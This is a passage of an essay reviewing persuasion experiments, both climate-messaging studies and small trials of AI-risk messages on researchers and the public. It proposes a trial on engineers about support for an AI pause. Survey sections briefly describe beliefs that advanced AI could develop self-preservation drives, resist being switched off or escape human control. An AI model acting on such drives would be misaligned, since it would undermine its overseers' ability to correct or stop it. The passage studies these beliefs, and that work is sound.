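These findings predict that a technologist who hears "you must stop" will be angrier than one who hears reasons to consider a pause, but that gentler wording alone will persuade few people. They also predict that technologists will be more hostile to a proposed pause than to one already in force. Neither prediction shows whether a pause is wise, since people can get used to bad rules as well as good ones.

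Some of the threat also comes from the request itself. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, with 499 people in total, in which political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every pro-environmental appeal, whatever images it used. Still, people who feel threatened can be persuaded. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, on messages saying that scientists agree about climate change. On average, the messages had a small positive effect on attitudes, although other researchers had feared they would provoke conservatives.

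### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

People show solution aversion when they doubt a problem because accepting it would make an unwelcome remedy harder to refuse. Climate change is a natural test because, as Rode and Ditto (2021) point out, the usual remedies involve government intervention, which conflicts with conservatives' preference for small government.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, had Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market one, such as innovative green technology. The evidence for warming was the same in both cases.

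Press accounts of the results differ because they use different measures. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* reports that 55% of Republicans expected temperatures to rise by at least the amount given in the statement when the remedy was green technology, and 22% when it was regulation. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that 64% agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, when the remedy was green technology, and 17% when it was regulation. Among Democrats, the remedy made no difference.

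These gaps are very large, but the samples were small. Campbell and Kay's three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment had 188 and half were Republicans, each group would have contained only 47 Republicans. The true gap on the temperature question could then plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 points.

Liberals showed the same tendency on crime. Those who favoured gun control played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. *Not My Pandemic* later tested the idea on COVID-19 with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks when the text highlighted government rules. Liberals were less likely to support emergency approval of vaccines when the text highlighted market remedies, which shows that the framing changed their support for a policy but not that it made them doubt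 the disease.

*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four newer experiments in which liberals and conservatives disagreed more about how much an issue mattered when it was paired with one side's remedy. People can care more about a problem because they like its remedy, as well as less because they dislike it. The effect was partly due to a belief that one party's gain must be the other's loss.

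The prediction for AI is that technologists who dislike regulation, as most founders surveyed in 2017 did, will think AI less dangerous when a warning is paired with a proposal for a compulsory pause than with one for funding alignment research. Researchers could test this by giving engineers the same account of the Hugging Face breach, varying only the proposed remedy, and asking how likely they think a worse incident is.

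It can be reasonable to want more evidence before accepting an expensive remedy. The Bangor Daily News compares this to seeking a second opinion when a doctor recommends a costly treatment. The cost should affect how sure the patient needs to be before she agrees, but it doesn't make her any less likely to be ill. A technologist can therefore believe AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and still reject a pause that she thinks would barely reduce it. She makes a mistake only if she lowers her estimate of the risk because she dislikes the pause.

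Even then, a listener may infer something about the person giving the warning from the remedy he proposes. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a colleague warns her that it is. If he would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, her estimate should rise to 50%. But if he has wanted to stop the project for years, and would give the warning 60% of the time even without any danger, it should rise only to about 14%. Some of the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment may have reasoned this way, if the mention of a carbon tax made them suspect that the forecast was partisan.

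### Evidence that threatens a group

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that the threat is to a person's relations with her group. An ordinary citizen's opinion of climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose her friends' respect over it. She therefore has a reason, which she may not notice, to find fault with evidence that people like her reject. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition.

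*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants read a news article and then judged the validity of a study on climate change. Some read about scientists who wanted tighter limits on carbon emissions. Others read about scientists who wanted research on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. A control group read about something unrelated.

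Reading about geoengineering reduced the disagreement over the study between people who value enterprise and hierarchy and those who value equality and community. Kahan's explanation is that emission limits imply that industry has gone too far, while geoengineering presents human ingenuity as part of the answer. Those who read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, although some critics had worried that news of a technical fix would make people complacent.

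This is the closest of the climate experiments to the dispute over AI, because many technologists take pride in the same ingenuity. It predicts that a technologist will judge evidence of AI's dangers more fairly after reading about alignment as an engineering challenge than after reading that the industry must be restrained. Kahan's team measured how people received evidence, not whether reading about geoengineering led them to accept limits on emissions, so the experiment doesn't predict that she will support a pause. Less disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate views, because the two sides can converge if believers become more doubtful.

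Solution aversion could explain the same result. People who like enterprise may prefer geoengineering as a remedy whatever their friends think, so the experiment doesn't separate loyalty to a group from a dislike of regulation. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the remedy the same and vary which group appeared to support it.

Engineers may be as prone to bias as other people despite their skill with numbers, but there isn't good evidence that they are more prone to it. Kahan, Ellen Peters and their colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, numerate people interpreted it better than others did. When the same figures were about a ban on handguns, numerate people were much more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics, and this political gap was wider than among less numerate people. But Stagnaro,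 Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large and more representative American sample.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raise a deeper problem with this kind of research. People on opposite sides of politics usually start with different beliefs, and they may reasonably be more skeptical of a result that contradicts much of what they believe. An engineer who has seen ten predictions of disaster fail should doubt the eleventh more than a newcomer does. Their different reactions needn't mean that either is protecting an identity.

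### Arguing from the audience's values

If the same facts can seem threatening or attractive, an advocate might present restraint in terms of values the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, the best-known researchers on this kind of moral reframing, compared two environmental messages in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). One was about the harm people do to nature, and the other was about contamination and purity, which they expected to appeal more to conservatives. The purity message largely removed the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes.

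People seldom argue this way without prompting. In later experiments, Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and only 9% appealed to conservative values. When conservatives had to persuade liberals to make English the official language of the United States, only 8% appealed to liberal values.

Moral reframing belongs to a much larger field of research on matching messages to people's goals, needs and values, from which Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) gathered 702 experiments. Not every finding has held up. Baldwin and Lammers (2016) reported that conservatives responded better to environmental messages that compared the present with the past than to messages about the future, but Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2021) failed to reproduce some of the results.

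The purity message has since done fairly well in a test with 31,324 Americans. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Feinberg and Willer, compared 17 ways of encouraging climate action. One group read that pollution was tainting America's sacred landscapes and then wrote about whether to keep them pure. They scored six percentage points higher than people who saw no message on a measure that combined donations with a promise to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels. The increase was seven points among Republicans, on whom most of the other messages had little effect.

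The test was stronger than most because some of the outcomes were real actions. Participants could give money to an environmental organization, and the researchers delivered their letters to elected representatives. A message that presented protecting nature as patriotic increased letter writing the most, from 41% of participants to roughly 47%. But only a quarter of the participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, too few to show whether the effects lasted. The purity group had also spent time writing about nature, while the control group had not, so the moral language may not explain all of the difference between the groups.

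The most consistently effective approach was a message about successful campaigns and how good it feels to take part, rather than reframing. It increased public advocacy by ten points. If this carries over to AI, the prediction is that some technologists who now think a slowdown is hopeless would respond to examples of successful coordination, even if nobody appealed to a new value.

Misjudging an audience's values can make a message backfire. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people and found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Matching a climate message to a person's actual top value modestly increased concern, support for policies and similar outcomes. When the researchers assumed the wrong value, the message backfired among moderates and conservatives. Climate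 messages don't generally backfire, though. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair (2025) found no significant backfire at any level of political ideology from two of the most effective messages in another experiment.

If moral reframing works on technologists, they will be more open to a pause when an advocate presents it as a way to secure the benefits of AI. The gain will probably be modest and depends on knowing the audience. An advocate who appeals to liberty because she thinks founders are libertarians will misjudge most of them. Even an appeal to progress could fail with an engineer who mainly cares about the people AI might hurt.

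Support won in this way may also depend on the reason given for it. Someone who accepts a pause because she expects it to lead to faster progress later could reasonably withdraw her support once she thinks it reduces progress overall.

### When somebody argues back

Most persuasion experiments present only one side of an argument. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) tested what happens when someone replies. This is closer to the situation of technologists, who hear several sides, and accelerationists will probably answer any well-framed argument.

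In the experiment, 1,591 Americans each read one of ten invented news articles. Some articles contained about 300 words arguing that cutting greenhouse gas emissions would help the economy, national security or public health, or would fulfil the Christian duty to care for creation. Half of the articles ended with 142 words of climate change denial. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how emission cuts would affect their article's topic. The table shows how these ratings differed from those for a control article that contained neither an argument for cuts nor a denial.

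| Frame | Change with the frame alone | Change with the frame and the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Economic opportunity | +1.16 | +0.83 |
| National security | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| Public health | +0.36 | +0.21 (could be chance) |
| Christian stewardship | +0.12 (could be chance) | +0.47 |

The denial cancelled only the health frame's effect, which was already small. The economic and security frames lost about a third of their effect. The increase in the last row came only from non-religious participants, and McCright and colleagues think it may be an accident of the sample.

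The frames were much less successful at changing people's general views. People learned that cutting emissions could help the economy, but no frame made them more likely to believe in climate change or trust climate science. Only the economic frame increased support for cutting emissions.

The short denial did affect general views, especially among conservatives. Based on the published regression, it lowered support for emission cuts by about 0.64 points among extreme conservatives and 0.28 among moderates, and had almost no effect on extreme liberals. The denial always came last, which may have strengthened its effect. McCright and colleagues also suggest that it worked because people already knew such arguments from popular culture.

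A technologist might read that pacing AI will protect its benefits, and then read the familiar reply that pacing will hand the lead to China. The prediction is that she will remember that pacing has benefits, but that the reply will have more effect on whether she supports it. If so, an advocate would do better to answer the point about China than to refine how the benefits are presented.

### Messengers from the audience's own group

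People also judge a proposal by who supports it. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare plan and told some of them which party supported it. Liberals supported even the strict plan if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives supported even the generous one if they thought Republicans did. The students believed they had judged the plans on their content.

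A field experiment by Goldberg and colleagues (2021) is closer to a real campaign. For a month, they ran video ads about climate change aimed at Republicans in two congressional districts. The ads featured speakers whom conservatives might trust, including a retired general. Republicans' understanding of climate change rose by several percentage points. Because the speakers also appealed to conservative values, the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase was due to who was speaking. Goldwert and colleagues tested a message about support for climate action from non-partisan experts and leaders of both parties, and it didn't produce the largest increase in any of their main outcomes.

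These studies predict that an engineer will be more receptive to a request for restraint from other engineers than from a politician or a campaigner she thinks is hostile to technology. This is partly reasonable, because another engineer is more likely to know how training works and loses something if development slows. But Cohen's students supported whichever plan their party backed, so a trusted messenger can win support for a bad proposal as well as a good one. Accelerationists can use the same advantage. Andreessen is a founder himself, which makes him a more natural messenger for many founders than a philosopher is.

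### Why an explanation isn't a refutation

The mechanisms in this research also apply to advocates of restraint, who sometimes use it to explain why technologists disagree with them. Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments in which people judged information that either suited or challenged their politics. Liberals and conservatives were biased by nearly the same amount, with average correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. Critics replied that the experiments might not have tested both groups equally hard, but the results still give people on either side little reason to assume they are immune.

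Kafka and colleagues' finding about attractive remedies applies most directly to the safety side. Someone who already wants to curb big technology companies may find it easy to believe that AI is dangerous, because the danger would justify curbing them. An alignment researcher's salary, friendships and sense of purpose may depend on the risk being serious. If so, she has as much reason to resist good news about alignment as an investor has to resist bad news.

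An experiment also measures an average effect, so it can't show why a particular person disagrees. In the larger of Campbell and Kay's two gaps, 83% of the Republicans who read about regulation did not agree with the climate panel, compared with 36% of those who read about green technology. If nobody was more inclined to agree after reading about regulation than after reading about green technology, about four in ten of the doubters in the regulation group would have doubted the science whichever remedy they read about.

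Such an experiment also can't show which belief is correct. When Republicans' views of warming change with the remedy, researchers can compare both answers with a large body of climate science. There is no comparable standard for the chance that AI escapes human control. If engineers gave it a 10% chance after reading about alignment funding and a 3% chance after reading about a compulsory pause, the remedy would have affected their judgement. But the experiment couldn't show whether the pause made them underestimate the risk or the prospect of more funding made them overestimate it.

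The writer C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to his error. Suppose an investor says that a secret project could overtake a paused American lab within about two years. He may say so because a pause would cost him money. That possibility is a good reason not to take his word for it, but someone who wants a pause still has to answer his argument.

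## Trials of AI risk messages on researchers and the public

Most trials of messages about AI recruited members of the public. Two trials tested safety arguments on AI researchers, but both were so small that they could easily have missed an effect useful to a campaigner.

### Which introductions researchers liked

In 2022 Gates and Burns asked a random selection of machine-learning researchers who had published at three leading conferences to read or watch introductions to AI safety. The 28 who took part scored each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

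*More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first when Gates and Burns combined the three scores. Gates's own talk about the 97 interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, a language-model researcher, were roughly tied for second. Pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, came next. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard scored poorly, and Carlsmith's talk on existential risk came last. People in effective altruism admired both, so Gates and Burns suspected that advocates were sending researchers the wrong material.

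The researchers' comments fit this order. They wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical arguments, appeals to fear and a focus on existential risk, and they often asked for something "realistic" rather than "speculative".

But the scores measure how much researchers liked the texts, not whether they were persuaded. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and only the last of the four discusses AI risk at any length. Researchers may have liked them because they contained little to object to. Gates and Burns didn't test whether reading an uncontroversial text first makes someone more open to the argument about extinction a few months later.

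The trials also compared whole texts, which differed in content, style and author. A researcher may have scored Steinhardt above Cotra because he offered better evidence, or because he was a professor in the researcher's own field. Participants may also have favored Gates's talk because they had exchanged emails with Gates and were waiting to be paid, though they criticized the talk freely in their comments.

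With so few readers, only large differences in the scores are informative. Researchers usually want a trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. Even if all 28 people scored every text, a comparison of two texts would meet that standard only if their scores differed by about one point on the seven-point scale. The difference between Steinhardt and Carlsmith is probably real, but the order of the texts in the middle could easily change with another 28 people.

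### Four passages and nine beliefs

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

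The first passage was Russell's explanation of why alignment worries him. The second came from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mainly about the dangers of other technologies. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED news article on preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction.

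Afterwards, people agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Both shifts could have been due to chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

The trial was too small to support Field's interpretation of this result as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews, or the suggestion that some may be defensive. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups of that size, a comparison of final answers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about a full point on the five-point scale. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer might reduce that to 0.6 points, but that is still equivalent to six in ten readers moving a whole step after less than five minutes' reading. The experts may have been stubborn, or the passages may have had a modest effect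 that the trial missed.

Field's readers responded best to Russell's passage out of the four they read, although his piece had finished in the middle of Gates and Burns's ranking. The other texts may have been weaker the second time. Some of Field's readers made the same complaints as readers in 2022. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to forecasts made by extending a line on a graph.

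### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's first round of answers is more informative than the change between rounds, because it doesn't depend on splitting a small sample four ways. The beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, anyone could switch off a misbehaving system, and warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

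Many people didn't belong wholly to either cluster. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention even if campaigners exaggerate it.

Many of these experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", which covers the instrumental incentives that Gates described to researchers, such as a reason to stay switched on. "Scalable oversight" means ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew that term well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

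Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The gap in trust in the off switch is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Of the roughly 26 people who knew scalable oversight well, about four trusted the off switch. But the sample included up to ten safety researchers, nearly all of whom knew the term and distrusted the switch. Without ten such people, four of the remaining 16 trusted it, or 25%, and with so few people the difference from the comparison group's 41% could be due to chance. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, instead of the other way round.

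Only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Respondents from industry disagreed even more strongly than safety researchers, with an average score of 1.86 compared with 2.14, though fewer than 20 respondents were from industry. This is encouraging for anyone who presents alignment as ordinary engineering, but it isn't evidence that engineers would accept a pause. People from industry were more divided than safety researchers over how soon anyone should build AGI.

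### Separate arguments, and a decoy about music

The trials on the public are larger. In 2024 AI Impacts ran four informal polls with about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or become substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling it was and estimated the probability again. One argument was a decoy that claimed only that AI would contribute a lot to making music.

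In the first poll, a list of counter-arguments followed each argument. Of the 40 people who took it, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them, though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts left the counter-arguments out of two later polls, in which estimates rose on average. It didn't randomly assign people to see the counter-arguments, so the polls may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the climate experiment by McCright and colleagues, in which a short denial weakened support for cutting emissions.

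The arguments had a small effect when presented without counter-arguments. In the main poll of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer, for an average increase of 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect and people moved up or down at random, a gap at least as wide as the one between those who raised and those who lowered their estimates would still appear about one time in 17. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often than those who typed a number.

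The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about people misusing AI or losing control of ordinary human processes. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of rival were less effective. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, probably because it cited experts who put the risk at around 5%. Half of the participants had started at 11% or more, so they found that figure reassuring. It might alarm an engineer who had started at 1%. An advocate therefore has to know what an audience already believes, as well as what it values.

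The decoy argument, about AI changing music, shows that ratings can be a poor measure of persuasion. People rated it the third most compelling argument, but it was among the three worst at raising their estimates of extinction risk, as it should have been. They may have rated it highly because they agreed that AI will probably change music. Similarly, a text that researchers like, such as Steinhardt's, may do little to change what they believe.

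### Fear, hope and doomsday

For a dissertation, an Oxford master's student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article on how powerful AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the dangers, one described promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause on some AI development.

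All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased support slightly more than the other two, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. Its readers had more confidence that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible than the fearful one. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people a little more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks.

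This was one student's first experiment, with many outcomes and no firm hypotheses, and it used only one article for each emotion. The hopeful article also told readers that people were making progress on the problem, so the articles differed in information as well as mood. The safest conclusion is that fear can help an advocate who wants a pause, but an advocate who wants a regulator also needs to persuade people that regulation can work. Losing credibility might do more harm among engineers than among the public, given how often researchers complained about speculation.

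*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested language that gives machines human qualities. Critics say phrases such as "how they think" mislead readers about what AI can do. The researchers produced two versions of articles on language models and recommendation systems, one with such phrases and one with plainer substitutes, and compared how much readers' opinions changed. The final sample was 815 Americans, including a separate group described below.

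The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, they favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control and trust in safety testing, and were inconclusive on the thirteenth. Longer exposure could still have an effect, since people see such phrases every day.

The separate group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. They came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. It was unclear whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, although that is the belief one would most expect such a text to change.

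The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for advocates, because several forms of restraint rely on tests. A reader who trusts no test has little reason to support a rule that lets a lab continue once its model passes. The evidence is limited, though, because Hou and colleagues only compared the group's answers before and after reading. They also asked different questions about testing each time, which may explain some of the drop.

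### Jobs, children and data centres

Two recent studies tried to find out which AI dangers would move people to act. One of them, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages, and repeated this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times.

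The theme of a message mattered more than its style. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the messages reliably but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is on its own. Some message must come last even if all 18 are persuasive, and there was no control group to show whether any of them changed people's minds. Trippenbach's own focus groups cast doubt on the top-ranked message, because people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

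Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, went further by offering people something to do. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised AI safety campaigners evidence they could use immediately. In the finished trial, published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults each read about one of several AI harms, assigned at random. Social Change Lab then combined measures of their willingness to act into an index.

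Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were more willing to act on harms that were happening now and that affected others they felt responsible for.

The top theme scored exactly 100, so the index probably shows where each theme stands relative to the others. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't necessarily mean that it produced a seventh as much action as the top theme. If the trial kept the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people, enough to detect a gap of about eight percentage points in petition signing. The order of the top and bottom themes is therefore more reliable than the order in the middle.

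Extinction was the weakest theme in both studies, and since one used forced choices and the other random assignment, this is the firmest finding about the public. The results differ on jobs, which came first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test the environment. Britons and Americans may also differ, or people may find the subject of jobs compelling but not act on it.

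According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia became more concerned after reading stories about AI harm, and stories with one identifiable victim had more effect than statistics. The economist Abel Brodeur and his colleagues found that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation, and that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. This mildly challenges advice about choosing the right messenger, although neither scientists nor journalists belong to the typical reader's own group.

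In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about AI causing human extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans feared extinction from AI. A message that only announces the danger would tell most of those people nothing new.

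### An evening at Harvard

A longer conversation may persuade people when a paragraph doesn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counter-arguments for about 35 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

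The audience's average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the audience raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest did not change it. Support for making the risk a global priority was already at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%.

| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
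|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most. None of the ten experts moved up and only two moved at all, but this is weak evidence that knowledge makes people harder to persuade. If each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people in the row above, there would still be about a one in twelve chance that none of them did. They also called themselves experts on the debate, and may never have built an AI system.

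The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and their median estimate started at about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Without a control group, the survey can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of Kestin's questions or an hour spent thinking about the subject.

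Field found that people who knew the safety arguments worried more. At Harvard, knowing the arguments made no difference to people's estimates of the risk before the talk, and newcomers gave higher estimates after it. The most likely reason for the different results is selection, because newcomers who go to a talk about extinction are already inclined to take it seriously, while an engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may have ignored the subject because she thinks it's silly.

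### Comparing the results

| Trial | Audience | Message | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and Burns | 28 AI researchers | Introductions to AI safety | Liking, agreement, informativeness | Technical pieces by researchers did best |
| Field | 111 AI experts, 87 after reading | Three warnings and a news article | Nine beliefs | Small shifts that could be chance |
| AI Impacts | About 500 Americans in the main poll | Ten arguments and a decoy | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points on average |
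| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 Americans | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article | Perceived risk and policy support | Fear did most for perceived risk and a pause; all three raised support for regulation |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 messages on six themes | Choice of most and least compelling | Jobs first, extinction last |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Texts on different AI harms | Index of willingness to act | Environment 100, extinction 14 |
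| Hou and colleagues | 815 Americans | Human-like or plain wording; a separate Doomsday packet | 13 measures of opinion | Little or no effect of wording; Doomsday readers trusted testing less |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | Talk and discussion | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | +6 points on average |

The outcomes in the table aren't interchangeable. In two other experiments, with 14,779 people, conversations with AI models raised petition signing by nearly 20 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that effects on attitudes were related to effects on behavior. A message that changes people's estimates of risk may therefore not be the one that persuades them to sign a petition.

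Researchers and the public seem to dislike some of the same messages for different reasons. Members of the public prefer messages about dangers close to their own lives to messages about extinction. The researchers in the two expert studies objected that the argument was speculative and asked for data. A campaign about children and chatbots addresses the public's concerns, but it doesn't show researchers how a system could escape control. It might even confirm a researcher's suspicion that campaigners will use any grievance available.

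The frames also lead to different policies. Someone who signs a petition because data centres use too much water may be satisfied when a lab recycles the water, even if it still trains the same model. Any support this argument wins is for limiting data centres, which may or may not slow frontier AI.

An account of the Hugging Face breach might suit both audiences, because it would give the public a real event with an identifiable victim and give researchers a mechanism. The breach happened after all the trials in the table, so none of them could have tested such an account.

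### The missing trial on engineers

Apart from the few industry respondents in Field's sample, nobody appears to have randomly assigned software engineers, founders or frontier lab staff to different AI risk messages. Most advice about persuading technologists is therefore untested on them. Nobody has compared a request for alignment research with a request for a pause, or an appeal to progress with an appeal to fear, on these groups. Nobody has tested on them the argument that present methods are bad engineering, messages from fellow engineers, replies to the point about China, or the jobs, children and environment themes that work on the public.

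A useful trial would give engineers the same short account of the Hugging Face breach, followed by one of eight messages. Each would combine a proposal, either more alignment research or a compulsory pause, with a reason, either preventing a catastrophe or securing AI's benefits. Half of the readers would also see a closing reply that China would take the lead. A control group would read the account with a decoy like the one about music, to measure how much people's answers change just because they are asked twice.

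Everyone would then answer the same questions, whichever version they had read: how likely people are to lose control of AI, whether labs should spend more on alignment, and whether the law should require a waiting period before a new model can help build the next, or a pause. This would let researchers tell whether a softer message increases support for the same policy or only proposes a weaker one. They would also offer participants something to do, such as signing a public statement or completing an hour's alignment exercise, and repeat the questions three months later.

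The number of people needed for each side of a comparison is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between a person's answers before and after reading. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Smallest difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per side, without earlier answers | People per side, if r is 0.7 |
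|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 89 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 800 |

Each of the three choices splits the readers in half, so the same sample can serve all three comparisons. With 1,600 readers, 200 for each version, the trial could detect differences in opinion as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

The trial would need more people to measure actions than opinions. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% in the share of readers who sign would take about 1,250 readers on each side of the comparison, or 2,500 in total. With that many, researchers could also detect whether an appeal to progress raises support for a pause more than for alignment research, if the difference is at least 0.16 standard deviations. A control group of 625 would bring the total to 3,125. If half of the readers answered again after three months, researchers could still detect lasting differences in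 opinion of about 0.11 standard deviations.

About 8% of the people Field emailed stayed past the reading, and at that rate the trial would need to invite roughly 40,000 engineers. That is fewer than half the almost 100,000 researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited to their survey. Founders and lab staff would need separate trials, because a different reaction among a few hundred people at the labs would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary engineers. A trial with 400 lab employees could detect differences in opinion of 0.2 standard deviations, but only a large effect on signatures. The labs would probably have to help recruit them, and some employees might then wonder whether their answers were private.

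## How engineers came to accept safety rules in earlier technologies

Trials on engineers are lacking, but history offers some evidence. Engineers in older industries have accepted many limits that they or their employers first opposed. In several cases, records show how many people died before and after a rule.

### Steam boilers

Boilers on early American steamboats often burst. The main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed them water, so the pumps stopped when the boat stopped at a landing. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal weakened in the heat. Crews could also add to the danger by overriding safety devices. In 1831, the boiler of an early locomotive exploded and killed the fireman, who had reportedly held down the safety valve because its noise annoyed him (McDonald, 1993, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*).

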